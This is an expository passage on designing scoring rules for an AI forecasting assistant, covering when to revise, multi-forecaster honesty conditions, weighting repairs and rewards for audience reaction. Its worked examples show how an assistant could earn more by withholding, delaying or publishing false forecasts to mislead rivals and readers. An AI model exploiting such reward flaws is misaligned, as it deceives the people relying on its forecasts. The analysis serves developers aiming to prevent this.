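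With ten weeks left and a disagreement of $4, the assistant expects to earn 1.14 by forecasting now and again in five weeks, compared with 0.71 by waiting and forecasting once. Most of the difference arises because the weekly news shrinks the expected gap between the two estimates from $4 to $2, and the assistant gets no credit for what readers learn by themselves. Even if the assistant agrees with the public exactly, it expects to earn more by forecasting early (0.34 instead of 0.31), because it can still tell readers that the $100 estimate is more certain than they thought.

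The same result holds when the expert has spoken before, though the argument is longer because readers are then combining its old forecast with later news. The expert should revise whenever it has a new signal and permission to speak, however small the change. It has no reason to save up small changes for one impressive revision.

Azar, Ban and Mansour (2016), in *When should an expert make a prediction?*, found that an expert with only one chance to speak should instead wait until its disagreement with the public is large enough, and that the threshold is higher for better experts. With two periods left and a disagreement of d, speaking now is worth d²/4 and waiting is worth d²/8 + q/4 on average, plus a constant that is the same in both cases. The expert should therefore speak only if d² is at least 2q. If d is 1, an expert with q = 0.2 speaks and one with q = 0.6 stays silent. The better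 expert's disagreements with the public are larger on average, so it has more to gain by waiting.

With a long time left, the expert becomes very choosy. Azar and colleagues computed that the threshold for ten million periods is about 2.5 times the typical size of the disagreement, a level the disagreement would exceed only about one time in a hundred. Below that threshold, the expert waits even when the disagreement is already larger than usual and will probably shrink. It has little to lose by waiting, because it can still count on a fairly ordinary opportunity later, and there is no upper limit on what it might gain.

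A product that allows only one alert per question would therefore reward its best assistant for keeping quiet. If the assistant is allowed to revise its forecast, it no longer has that reason to wait, because speaking now doesn't use up its only chance.

### What the whole series is worth

An expert who forecasts in every one of the last T periods can expect a total of

½ [ln(1/(1 − q)) + ln(2/(2 − q)) + … + ln(T/(T − q))].

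For q = 0.6, this gives 1.10 over ten weeks, 1.78 over a hundred and 2.47 over a thousand. For a long series, the total grows roughly as (q/2) log T, so at q = 0.6 ten times as many periods add only about 0.69. A developer can therefore lengthen the series considerably without greatly increasing the expected bill.

The reward varies across the series. In the ten-week example, the first forecast is worth 0.46, an average taken before anyone knows how much the assistant and the public will disagree. The first weekly revision is worth only 0.03 on average and the last 0.18. Later revisions earn more because a week's private information removes a larger share of the remaining uncertainty as the delivery date approaches.

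With only one forecast, the expected reward grows much more slowly, like q log log T. For q = 0.6 and ten million periods, the earlier formula gives about 4.8 and this one about 1.7. Log log T comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a random walk strays from its starting point over a long time. The single expert in effect waits for an unusually large excursion, and a longer wait makes these only slightly larger. Both formulas describe only growth and leave out smaller terms that matter for real questions. The closest bounds that Azar and colleagues prove for the single forecast apply only to series of more than 10²³ periods, although their computations up to ten million periods show the same slow growth.

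### How far a real assistant meets the conditions

The theorem assumes a single expert whose quality everyone knows, normally distributed signals with known variances, and dates fixed in advance. Real forecasting assistants don't meet most of these conditions.

Ban and colleagues warn that neither honesty nor promptness is guaranteed when there are several experts. Ban later worked out exactly when the log score keeps the assistant honest and prompt over three turns, in which the assistant speaks, a rival speaks, and the assistant speaks again. It depends on the relative size of the assistant's and rival's errors and on how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose the signals are normally distributed and there is no informative initial public estimate. If both forecasters are equally accurate, the assistant stays honest and prompt at any correlation from −0.5 up to just short of 1. If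 the assistant's typical error is half as large as its rival's, the correlation has to be between −0.37 and 0.5. The quadratic score, the other common proper rule, never keeps the assistant honest in this setting, which is a strong reason for a developer to prefer the log score.

The correlation between AI forecasters can easily be higher than 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, Ban's condition fails if the assistant's typical error is less than about 77% of its rival's. An assistant that is clearly better than other systems with similar training would then have a reason to mislead them. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the study measured errors in probabilities and Ban's formula applies to normal signals. Still,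 the three chatbots' errors are far from independent, and using several experts would be safe if their errors were independent.

Ban's earlier paper concluded that any number of experts would be honest if all their signals were jointly normal. The later condition contradicts this and is the better guide, because it comes from directly calculating how much of a lie remains after the rival adds its own signal. The earlier proof instead uses an average relationship between successive forecasts, which generally gives the wrong answer when signals are correlated.

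The second condition, known quality, stops the expert from lying about its own precision. Readers who know q also know the variance of a $104 forecast, so the expert can misstate only the central figure. A false claim of precision would lower the expected reward for a single forecast, but Ban's analysis of repeated forecasts does not cover this kind of lie. A developer can estimate q from past questions. If the public's squared error with ten weeks left averages 10 and the assistant's averages 4, then q is 0.6. But q would have to be the same at every stage of a question, and it could change whenever the developer updates the assistant.

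Readers must also believe that the assistant has taken account of everything the public knows. In the model, they move all the way to its forecast even if q is low, because their own information adds nothing. The people in the advice experiments moved only between a third and a half of the way, so they evidently thought their own opinion still had some value, and they may have been right. A developer can test whether the public's estimate helps to predict outcomes once the assistant's forecast is known. If it does, the assistant is overlooking something, and an audience that takes its forecast at face value would be making a mistake.

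Ban and colleagues cite work by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showing that experts who want to appear well informed generally don't tell the truth, because they have a reason to imitate someone more accurate. A fixed, known q removes that motive from the model, but users of a commercial assistant judge its quality all the time.

The third condition fits prices and economic statistics better than events. Prices are often closer to lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, and the same proof works after taking logarithms. Ban also notes that the steps needn't be equal in size. The theorem would allow for a calendar of central bank meetings, each expected to bring a known amount of news, but not for a surprise resignation.

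Yes-or-no questions are a more serious problem, and Ban and colleagues say their result may not extend to them. When the assistant shifts a normal forecast from $104 to $106, readers remain as uncertain as before. But a probability p has variance p(1 − p), so raising a forecast from 50% to 95% also cuts the apparent variance from 0.25 to 0.05. The assistant can't lie about the probability without also changing how certain readers are, so the simple comparison of V and v no longer works.

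Recent models of prediction markets show the same difference. In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026), prices stay between 0 and 1 and must finish at one end or the other, and the size of their movements depends on the current price and the time left. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) converts prices to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, but still needs jumps to represent news. Switching to log-odds therefore doesn't make a yes-or-no question fit the theorem's model.

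None of this proves that an assistant will lie on such questions. Ban goes too far in arguing that, when a rival speaks in between, honesty is optimal only if one forecaster knows everything the other knows. The calculation holds the rival's forecast fixed while averaging over the two outcomes, but a rival with real evidence will tend to give higher probabilities to events that are going to happen. The example with the public clue allows for this, and there the honest 70% came out best. It is an instance of a known result, which Ban recounts in a 2018 paper, that the log score leads a forecaster to reveal everything in its first round if signals are independent once the outcome is known. The 2017 theorem therefore can't settle whether honesty is optimal for yes-or-no questions, and a developer has to examine how the evidence is related.

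The schedule is the easiest condition for a developer to control. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, each agent researches a question and reports a probability on a series of dates before the event closes. Such a schedule meets the theorem's condition as long as nobody changes the dates in response to what the agent reports.

Many notification systems don't work this way, because they contact readers only when a forecast has changed a lot. Ban and colleagues warn about a similar rule, which lets the expert speak again only if its last forecast differs from the market's by more than some threshold. The expert may then distort its forecast to get another turn.

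Suppose readers are at 50% and the assistant believes 60%. Next week it will learn something that moves it to either 68% or 52%, with equal probability, and no public news will arrive in the meantime. The service publishes any first forecast but, to spare readers some emails, sends a revision only if the number has changed by at least ten points. If the assistant honestly publishes 60%, the service will send neither revision, and the assistant can expect a total reward of 0.020. If it publishes 52%, it can move readers to 68% after good news and leave them at 52% after bad news, for an expected total of 0.034. The ten-point rule gives the assistant this reason to misreport, since honest forecasts would also earn 0.034 without it.

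## Checking whether delay or deception pays, and repairing the schedule

On Sunday an expert receives a clue about Wednesday's price of a commodity. The public gets its own clue on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. Each clue is the true price plus or minus an error of the same size, and a separate fair coin flip determines the sign. If one clue is $98 and another is $102, the price must be $100, because the errors are equal and opposite. If two clues are identical, the second adds no information.

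Ban uses this example to show why a far-sighted (non-myopic) expert may keep quiet. If the expert publishes its Sunday clue, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue differs and the public works out the price without help. The expert gets to announce the exact price only if the first two clues match and Tuesday's differs, which has a 25% chance. If the expert hides its Sunday clue, the public can't work out the price on Monday. By Tuesday, there is a 75% chance that at least two of the expert's three clues differ, which lets it announce the exact price.

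The silent expert also gives up the reward for a Sunday forecast. Suppose one clue raises the readers' expected log score by 0.5, and knowing the exact price would raise it by 3 in total. The honest expert expects a reward of 0.5 on Sunday and a quarter of the remaining 2.5 on Tuesday, or about 1.13 altogether. The silent expert expects three quarters of 2.5, or about 1.88. In general, silence earns a higher expected reward if knowing the exact price raises the score more than three times as much as a single clue does. For a price that can take any value, an exact forecast has an infinite log score, so silence always earns a higher reward.

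This can't happen in the model behind the 2017 theorem, where no combination of clues reveals the answer early. A developer whose assistant works in a different setting needs a way to check whether it can happen there.

### What a lie costs and what it earns back

The previous section explained that an assistant speaking before and after a rival does best by leaving the rival as little as possible to earn. Ban turns this into a test that compares two quantities for every false forecast the assistant could make:

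cost now = KL(g, ĝ)

expected return later = average of KL(h, ĥ)

Here g is the assistant's true belief and ĝ is the false forecast. After the rival adds its own evidence, readers believe h if the assistant was honest and ĥ if it lied. The average is over everything the rival might know. Honesty is the best strategy if no lie has an expected return greater than its cost.

Ban shows that if several people forecast between the assistant's turns, the developer can treat them as a single rival who has all their evidence. The developer then only needs to apply the test to each pair of consecutive forecasts by the assistant. The test assumes that the others are honest and believe the assistant, so it shows whether honesty is an equilibrium, but not how the assistant should respond to a rival who lies.

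### Evidence that overlaps and evidence that combines

Checking whether silence pays is simpler. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that under the log score, the expected payment for revealing a signal equals the signal's mutual information with the outcome, given what is already public. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. An assistant deciding whether to speak before or after its rival therefore only has to compare how informative its signal is on its own with how informative it is once the rival's signal is known.

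The assistant earns more by reporting before the rival if their signals are substitutes, as in the previous section's example with the public clue, and more by waiting if the signals are complements.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) proved in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that, under the log score, honest and immediate forecasting is the only equilibrium of the type they study when signals are independent once the outcome is known. This is the result mentioned in the previous section, and it applies to many yes-or-no questions. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Once you know which materials the factory used, learning that one customer's product broke doesn't help you predict whether another's will. Customers who bet on the quality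 of the materials therefore have no reason to hide or misreport what happened to their own product.

Honest and immediate betting is no longer an equilibrium when signals are independent to begin with and jointly determine the outcome. Chen and colleagues give the example of voters who each know their own vote and bet on the election.

An invented example shows how much the assistant can gain from delay or deception. Three regulators will vote on a merger, which needs two yes votes to pass. Without further information, each regulator is equally likely to vote yes or no. The assistant has learned that one regulator will vote yes, and a rival knows how a different regulator will vote. The assistant forecasts first, the rival adds its information, and the assistant then forecasts again. Everyone believes everyone else, and the service limits forecasts to between 1% and 99%.

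| Assistant's first forecast | Expected reward now | Expected reward for second forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (honest) | 0.131 | 0 | 0.131 |
| None (readers stay at 50%) | 0 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 25% (false) | −0.418 | 1.149 | 0.730 |

The lie earns such a large reward because the rival's regulator will vote no half the time. In those cases, readers think they know of two no votes and lower their forecast to 1%, when the real chance is 50%. Without the 1% limit, they would lower it to zero, and the assistant's expected reward for correcting them would be infinite. The developer should therefore set such limits before trying any other repair.

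Complements can also leave information undisclosed without anyone noticing. Kong and Schoenebeck describe two people who each toss a coin in private and forecast an outcome that depends on whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, although together they could work out the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this kind of false consensus can't happen if signals are independent once the outcome is known. In that case, if none of n forecasters expects to gain more than ε by revealing what it still knows, all the undisclosed information together is worth at most nε. For other kinds of evidence, a developer shouldn't take agreement between forecasters as a sign that they have disclosed everything.

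Real evidence often combines information others also have with information that is useful only alongside theirs. Chen and Waggoner describe two signals that each contain the same fact, plus half of a puzzle that can be solved only with both halves. An assistant with such a signal may want to publish the shared fact immediately and keep its half of the puzzle until last. Their theorem about rushing therefore requires signals to be substitutes in a strict sense, where every partial hint is worth less once others have spoken. They also prove that if signals fail this requirement, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium for some order of turns.

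Whether signals are substitutes also depends on how the developer scores forecasts. Chen and Waggoner show that signals that are independent given the outcome are substitutes under the log score, but not always under the quadratic, or Brier, score, which is based on squared errors in probability. They suggest an event with a 90% starting probability and two independent clues that are each right 80% of the time. Under the quadratic score, revealing the first clue is worth 0.030 and the second 0.038, so a forecaster scores more by going second. Under the log score, the values are 0.073 and 0.059.

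The quadratic score behaves this way because a single clue rarely shifts a confident starting forecast far, while two that agree can overturn it. Schoenebeck and colleagues found a more extreme case with a 2% starting probability and clues that are again right 80% of the time. In that case, the third report is worth the most, so an agent who expects to be first will wait. Rare events are among the things people most want early warning of, which is another reason to prefer the log score for them.

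### When the errors are normally distributed

For numerical forecasts with normal errors, Ban's test gives an exact answer. Suppose the assistant and its rival are equally accurate, and readers have no useful estimate to begin with. Ban's formula then simplifies so that the assistant earns back a fraction

1 / (2(1 + ρ))

of the cost of any lie, where ρ is the correlation between its errors and its rival's. With independent errors, the fraction is one half. At ρ = −0.5 it reaches one, which is why the log score keeps the assistant honest only at or above that correlation. At −0.8 the assistant earns back 2.5 times what the lie cost.

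Negative correlation means the two forecasters tend to err in opposite directions, much like the clues of $98 and $102. Their combined estimate is much more accurate than either alone, so the assistant can earn a lot by first making that estimate worse and then correcting it.

The threshold also depends on what readers already know. If their starting estimate is as precise (measured as one over the variance) as each forecaster's own signal, the correlation must be at least −0.27 instead of −0.5. If it is ten times as precise, the correlation must be at least −0.05. So when readers know more at the start, a weaker negative correlation between errors is enough to undermine the assistant's honesty.

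Positive correlation between the forecasters' errors can make lying profitable when the assistant is the better forecaster. Suppose the correlation is 0.77, the figure the previous section reported for leading chatbots, and the assistant's typical error is half its rival's. Readers can then use the difference between the two forecasts to estimate the shared error and subtract it, which means giving the assistant's forecast a weight of 1.28 and the rival's a weight of −0.28. A $1 lie by the assistant therefore shifts the readers' estimate by $1.28, and that estimate is also more precise than the assistant's forecast alone. The assistant earns back 1.94 times the cost of the lie. If its typical error were instead twice its rival's, it would earn back only 37% and have no reason to lie.

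As the previous section noted, the Brier score never keeps the assistant honest in this setting, because its penalty for a wildly wrong forecast levels off, and does so at a higher value when forecasts are more precise. The rival's evidence makes the readers' estimate more precise, so the assistant can gain more by correcting a huge lie than it lost by telling it. With two equally accurate, independent forecasters, lies larger than about 2.7 times the assistant's typical error raise its total reward, and smaller ones lower it. (Ban gives a narrower range in which small lies lose, but uses an incorrect formula for the normal density.) A developer who tested only small distortions would wrongly conclude that the Brier score was safe.

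### Changing what the assistant earns

If the test shows that participants can earn more through delay or deception, the developer can change the payment. Ban proposes three repairs. The simplest is to pay every participant the full score of the last forecast before the outcome. Everyone then wants that forecast to be as good as possible, so nobody benefits from misleading the others or never sharing what they know. But participants have no reason to share information early, since only the last forecast counts. People who know nothing also earn as much as everyone else, and the total payment grows with each new participant. If the sponsor refused to pay anyone who repeated the current forecast, uninformed participants would start making pointless small changes to it.

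In another repair, the sponsor scores each forecast by how much it improves on the previous one, then pays the expert only for the lowest of the expert's scores. A second forecast can never raise this minimum, so the expert speaks once and tells the truth. The sponsor has to verify identities, because an expert with two accounts could speak twice. For a forecasting assistant, however, this repair is worse than the problem it solves. The assistant would never revise its forecast, and it would again have to decide when to use its only chance to speak, which is the problem Azar and colleagues studied.

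Ban's preferred repair gives less weight to later forecasts. If a forecast p made at time t replaces a forecast p′ made at time t′, the payment is

k(t) S(p) − k(t′) S(p′),

where S is the score and k is a weight that falls over time. An assistant that plans to mislead people now and correct them later loses at today's high weight and gains at a lower one.

In the merger example, suppose scores count in full up to and including the assistant's first forecast, and at 40% from the rival's forecast onwards. Honesty still scores 0.131, but silence now scores 0.4 × 0.211 = 0.084, and the lie scores −0.418 + 0.4 × 1.149 = 0.041. Honesty scores highest whenever the later weight is below about 48%. A weight of 60% would be enough to discourage silence but would leave the lie scoring more than honesty, so the developer has to check both.

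For normally distributed errors, the ratio of the early weight to the later one must be at least the factor that the assistant would otherwise earn back. The minimum ratio is 2.5 for equally accurate forecasters with a correlation of −0.8, and 1.94 for the better of the two forecasters in the chatbot example. Ban's wording leaves it unclear which later forecast sets the second weight. The payment formula shows that it is the last forecast made between the assistant's turns, because the assistant pays off that forecast when it returns.

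No ratio is large enough when errors are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. Weighting also doesn't fix the three-day example, because the exact answer there is worth infinitely more than a single clue.

A drawback of steep weights is that later forecasts soon count for very little. If the weight halves with each forecast, the tenth revision counts for about a thousandth as much as the original forecast. Ban suggests counting forecasts instead of days, so that the weight falls quickly when people revise often and hardly at all in quiet periods. The discount matters most just after a shock such as a profit warning, because all the analysts are then reacting to the same news and their private information is highly correlated. The sponsor can restore the weight later, ideally without announcing the date, so that nobody can save up information for it.

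### An assistant without rivals

Ban's repair doesn't work for an assistant that is the only one moving its readers. The weighted scores cancel just as the unweighted ones do, leaving only the last and starting scores. Waiting can even earn the assistant more. In the port example, readers start at 30% and the assistant believes the chance of a strike is 60%. If the weight is 1 through Wednesday and 0.5 on Friday, publishing on Wednesday earns 0.19 on average, while publishing on Friday earns 0.53.

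The difference comes from the negative sign of the log score. A forecast of 60% has an expected log score of −0.67, so halving the score raises it. An assistant that publishes on Wednesday can get the same bonus by repeating 60% on Friday. Ban recognises this oddity and suggests awarding the bonus automatically. Wednesday and Friday are then equally good for the assistant, so it still has no reason to choose Wednesday.

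Chen and colleagues propose a slightly different discount, which Ban describes as applying one weight to both the new and the old score. The payment is then

k(t) [S(p) − S(p′)].

The assistant now earns 0.19 if it publishes on Wednesday and half that if it waits until Friday, so it has an incentive to publish at once. Publishing 20% on Wednesday and 60% on Friday earns about 0.001, and repeating a forecast earns nothing.

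Ban objects that this version reduces bluffing without preventing it, and Chen and colleagues claim only a reduction. They also prove that in a market with no final round, discounting makes the price approach what it would be if everyone revealed everything they knew. But when the assistant speaks before and after a rival, this version can prevent lying too. A false first forecast changes the same two payments as under Ban's rule, and the later payment again has a lower weight, so lying stops being profitable if the weights fall steeply enough. Ban's proof doesn't cover this version because it relies on the market's total bill depending only on the first and last scores, but one can check the assistant's own reward directly.

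### Adding up full scores

Another approach is to add up or average full scores over every date a question is open, as Metaculus does. The scores don't cancel, because no forecast's score is subtracted from the next one's. If the port assistant waits from Wednesday until Friday to change 30% to 60%, its expected loss is 0.19 each for Wednesday and Thursday. Publishing a false 20% would make the expected loss even larger for each day that forecast stood.

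It also doesn't matter how the assistant's evidence relates to anyone else's. The assistant earns nothing by correcting a rival, so it has no reason to mislead one. Honesty is strictly best on every date, as long as publishing a forecast doesn't reduce what the assistant can learn later.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the developer also rewards the assistant for repeating public news, as with the outdated baseline in an earlier section. With many forecasters, the developer pays each of them for the same news. Subtracting a baseline helps if the assistant can't influence it. Suitable baselines include the forecast from before the question opened and the current beliefs of a control group that never sees the assistant's forecasts. If the developer instead subtracts the scores of rivals who read the assistant's forecasts, the assistant again has a reason to mislead them.

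The table compares the payments. The first four rows follow Ban's assessment, with the exception for an assistant without rivals added.

| What the assistant earns | Truthful | Prompt | Reveals everything by the end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log score | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Yes | Capped |
| Shared score of the final forecast | Yes | No | Yes | Grows with participants |
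| Lowest of its own changes in score | Yes | No | No | Capped |
| Full scores weighted by forecast date | With steep enough weights | Only if others also move readers | Yes | Capped |
| Change in score weighted by forecast date | With steep enough weights | With steep enough weights | Yes | Capped |
| Sum of full scores over all dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grows with participants and dates |

For one assistant and a modest number of questions, the sum of full scores is the safest choice, because the developer doesn't need to know anything about correlations. The weighted change in log score better suits a market with many participants, or a developer who wants to reward only what the assistant adds. A later section covers training an assistant on several dates at once.

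### When log scores rise above zero

Ban's weighting also requires that scores never be positive, because otherwise an honest forecast can earn less than silence. Ban states that the log score meets this requirement and that the sponsor can adjust any other score to meet it. This is true for probabilities but not for densities, whose logarithms have no upper limit, so some scores can still be positive after the sponsor subtracts a constant.

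Suppose an assistant forecasts inflation with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points. Its expected log score is 0.88. If the weight on the score has fallen from 1 to 0.5 since its last forecast, repeating that forecast loses 0.44 on average. Even if new evidence reduces the standard deviation to 0.09, publishing an honest revision loses 0.39 on average, so the assistant scores higher by saying nothing.

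The result also depends on the unit of measurement, so a developer could turn a penalty into a bonus by changing the unit. In basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the same forecast has an expected log score of −3.72, and repeating it gains 1.86.

One solution is to divide the possible outcomes into ranges, such as 2.0% to 2.1%, and score the log of the probability given to the range that occurs, which can't be positive. The other is to weight the change in log score, as Chen and colleagues do. Changing the unit adds the same constant to the old and new log densities, so the constant cancels when they share a weight. Repeating a forecast then earns zero, and an honest revision never has a negative expected reward.

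### Weights that depend on the outcome

Weighting by the date of the forecast is safe for a single report because everyone knows the weight when the assistant publishes. The weight multiplies the score by the same number whatever happens, so it doesn't change which report has the highest expected score. Weighting by the date of the payment can change which report that is, because the payment date may depend on the outcome.

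In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) study forecasters who value early rewards more than late ones. In their example, one player leads a best-of-three series by one game to nil, and a forecaster gives the probability that the leader will win the series. The sponsor pays as soon as the series is decided. If the leader wins the second game, the sponsor pays then, but the other player can win the series only after a third game. The forecaster therefore cares more about being right if the leader wins the series.

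If p is the true probability, e is the chance that the event happens early, and an early payment is worth 1 + r times as much as a late one, the best report is

(p + er) / (1 + er).

Hoga and Lehmann derive this for the quadratic score, but the result is the same for the log score. If the players are evenly matched, the leader has a 75% chance of winning the series, including a 50% chance of winning it in the second game. With r = 0.5, the forecaster does best by reporting 80%.

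The distortion is similar for questions about when something will happen. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster does best by multiplying the probability of each date by the present value of a reward paid on that date, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Their proof is for the continuous ranked probability score, a common score for whole distributions, but the result also holds for the log score. Suppose a volcano is certain to erupt within 20 years and is equally likely to do so at any time. A forecaster who discounts the future at 5% a year does best to report a 62% chance of an eruption in the first ten years, although the true chance is 50%.

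Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence, in data from a real tournament, that human forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they will happen early. Even an AI assistant that isn't impatient will learn to exaggerate the chance of whatever would settle the question soonest if its developer shrinks rewards that arrive late in training.

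For a question with a deadline, the developer can avoid this by making every payment at the deadline, even if the answer is known earlier, so that both outcomes have the same weight. This is less practical for a question that could stay open for decades. Hoga and Lehmann examine four possible solutions and conclude that paying for honest forecasts of such events is inherently difficult.

Averaging scores over time can introduce the same error even without discounting. Suppose a question asks whether a strike will start within two weeks, and it closes as soon as the strike starts. The strike has a 20% chance of starting this week and a 20% chance of starting next week. If the developer averages scores over the weeks the question was open, this week's forecast counts in full if the strike starts this week but only half otherwise. The assistant then does best by publishing 50% instead of its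 true 40%. If the developer always divides the total score by the two scheduled weeks, the assistant does best by publishing 40%.

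## Adding a reward for the audience's reaction

The repairs in the previous section change when and how a developer pays for accuracy. Suppose the developer also pays for readers' reactions, so that the assistant earns

change in log score + w × reaction,

where the weight w sets how much a reaction is worth compared with accuracy. For now, the audience takes forecasts at face value and the assistant makes only one revision.

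If the audience's reaction depends on the published forecast, giving that reaction even a tiny weight in the reward is generally enough to make some dishonest forecast earn a higher total reward than the honest one. The expected log score is almost flat around the honest forecast, so a small exaggeration barely lowers it, while the reaction reward starts to rise immediately. How far the assistant exaggerates depends on which reaction the developer rewards.

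### Paying for a higher probability

Suppose the reaction is simply the probability readers end up with. A news service could reward this without meaning to, if alarming forecasts attract more clicks. An assistant that believes p and publishes r gives up KL(p, r) in expected log score. Raising r a little further adds to this cost at the rate (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), a formula that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, also derive for traders with a stake in the final forecast. It adds to the reaction reward at the rate w. The assistant does best where the two rates are equal:

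r − p = w r(1 − r).

At w = 1 this simplifies to r² = p, so the assistant publishes the square root of its belief. A belief of 10% becomes a forecast of 32%, and 50% becomes 71%. The readers' starting belief doesn't appear in the formula, so the assistant exaggerates even when it has no new information. If readers already hold the correct 10%, the assistant moves them to 32%. This lowers their expected log score by 0.13, but the assistant gains 0.22 from the higher probability.

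Since r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, the exaggeration is at most w/4, or 2.5 percentage points at w = 0.1. But an exaggeration of that size is hard to detect from scores, because publishing 52.5% instead of 50% lowers the expected log score by only about 0.0012.

When the weight w on the audience's reaction is above 1, the assistant publishes high probabilities even for events it considers nearly impossible. As the assistant's own probability p approaches zero, the forecast that maximizes its expected reward approaches 1 − 1/w, which is 50% at w = 2.

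### Paying for movement or for agreement

A developer might instead pay for how far the forecast moves readers in either direction. In the commodity example, readers expect $100 with a variance of 10, and the assistant believes $104 with a variance of 4. Let d be the honest revision, here $4, and s the revision that the assistant publishes. The developer pays w times s²/(2 × 10), the squared movement divided by twice the readers' variance. Misreporting costs (s − d)²/(2 × 4) in expected log score. The best revision is then

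s = d/(1 − 0.4w),

where 0.4 is the assistant's variance divided by the readers'. At w = 1 the assistant overstates every revision by two thirds, so it publishes $106.67. Its expected impact score falls from 0.96 to 0.07, but the reaction payment rises from 0.80 to 2.22.

At w = 2.5 the denominator reaches zero. The reward for movement then grows as fast as the penalty for being wrong, and no finite forecast is best because a more extreme one always gets a higher total reward.

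In the model of Ban and colleagues, the ratio of variances is 1 − q, where q is the expert's quality. At w = 1 the assistant therefore multiplies its revisions by 1/q, which makes them about 5% too large when q = 0.95 and five times too large when q = 0.2. A less informed assistant's honest forecast has a wider range, so shifting its centre lowers the log score less.

Readers may also give poor ratings to forecasts that differ from what they already think. If the developer subtracts the same term instead of adding it, the best revision is d/(1 + 0.4w). At w = 1, revisions shrink by 29%, and the assistant publishes a forecast of $102.86.

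| Weight w | Belief of 10%, paid for a higher probability | Belief of $104, paid for movement | Belief of $104, penalised for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0% | $104.17 | $103.85 |
| 0.5 | 17.1% | $105.00 | $103.33 |
| 1 | 31.6% | $106.67 | $102.86 |
| 2 | 58.5% | $120.00 | $102.22 |
| 2.5 | 66.1% | No finite best forecast | $102.00 |

Rewarding movement is far more dangerous over a series of revisions, because the assistant loses no log-score reward by lying and then correcting the lie, provided nobody else moves the readers in between. Suppose the assistant publishes $90 and then $104, stating a variance of 4 each time. The scaled squared movements add up to 29.5, compared with 0.8 for going straight to $104. Even at w = 0.01, the detour adds 0.29 to the reward, and a larger detour would add more.

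A penalty for movement gives the assistant a reason to release its news in instalments. At w = 1, moving from $100 to $104 in four equal steps instead of one cuts the total penalty from 0.80 to about 0.43. Payments for a higher probability cancel over a series of forecasts, as log scores do, so they bias only the last forecast.

### When readers know about the bonus

Ban and colleagues chose a reward that encourages honesty, partly so that readers could adopt forecasts as they are. They warn that any other kind of reward would make predictions much harder to interpret. Readers who know the reward can try to correct for it, but the assistant will then adapt to their corrections.

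In the simplest case, the assistant exaggerates by a fixed amount and readers subtract it. Suppose the developer rewards the commodity assistant 0.25 for each dollar by which readers' estimate rises, and also applies the log score to the published number. The assistant does best by adding $1 to its own estimate, so if it believes $104, it publishes $105 and informed readers subtract $1. It can't stop exaggerating on its own, because readers would take an honest $104 to mean $103. Each exaggeration lowers its expected log score by 0.125 without misleading these readers.

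Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, prove that such codes exist under broad conditions when lying is costly and the quantity has no upper limit. If there is an upper limit, they note, reports can reveal everything only up to some threshold below it. Probabilities have a limit of 100%, but under the log score an assistant that publishes 100% risks an infinite loss, which leaves enough room for a complete code. If the developer pays for a higher probability at w = 1 and scores the published number, an assistant that believes 10% publishes 18.7%, and informed readers recover its belief from the formula

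p = 1 + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)/r.

The quadratic score limits the loss from publishing 100%. The corresponding code maps every belief above about 57% to 100%, so readers couldn't tell those beliefs apart.

The code also depends on the developer scoring the published number. If the developer scores only what readers believe after seeing the forecast, and every reader decodes it, the number has no direct effect on the reward. Economists call such a message cheap talk. Kartik and colleagues explain that, in the standard model, a sender whose interests conflict with the reader's can then convey only a rough range.

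Most audiences include some people who don't know about the bonus. Suppose the commodity assistant is trying to bring readers' average estimate to $105, which is $1 above its own. If a fifth of readers take forecasts at face value, it publishes $109. Those readers believe $109, the rest correctly infer $104, and the average is $105. If a tenth took forecasts at face value, it would publish $114. Telling more readers about the bonus therefore means that the rest are misled by a larger amount. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason to require financial firms to separate research from investment banking, which would protect naive investors without affecting those who can decode the research.

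In prediction markets, the people correcting for bias also have their own evidence. Chen, Gao and colleagues study two traders, Alice and Bob, who each forecast once, Alice first. Alice earns the change in log score plus an outside payment that rises with Bob's final forecast. She might be a vaccine manufacturer whose sales depend on a forecast of the flu season.

In one example from Chen, Gao and colleagues, Alice believes 64% after a good signal and 54% after a bad one, and her outside payment equals the final probability. Convincing Bob that her signal is good raises his final forecast, and so her payment, by 0.1. If Bob took her forecast at face value, Alice could publish 64% after a bad signal, losing 0.021 in expected log score to gain 0.1. But after a bad signal, publishing more than about 75% would lose her more than the 0.1 she could gain. She can therefore publish 75% after a good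 signal and be believed, losing 0.028 in expected log score. After a bad signal she publishes an honest 54%. The researchers compare this with the economist Michael Spence's theory that able workers acquire costly education to distinguish themselves from others.

Alice's exaggerated forecast proves that her news is good only if she is willing to forecast at least as high with good news as with bad. This is always true when her signal and Bob's are independent, but it can fail when they are related. In another of the paper's examples, at one setting of an adjustable parameter, Alice believes the event has a 4% chance after a good signal and a 2% chance after a bad one. With the good signal, she would forecast at most about 12%. With the bad signal, she would forecast up to about 66%, because Bob is then very likely to hold evidence that, together with a good signal from her, would convince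 him the event is certain. No forecast can therefore prove that her news is good, so Bob can't recover everything she knows.

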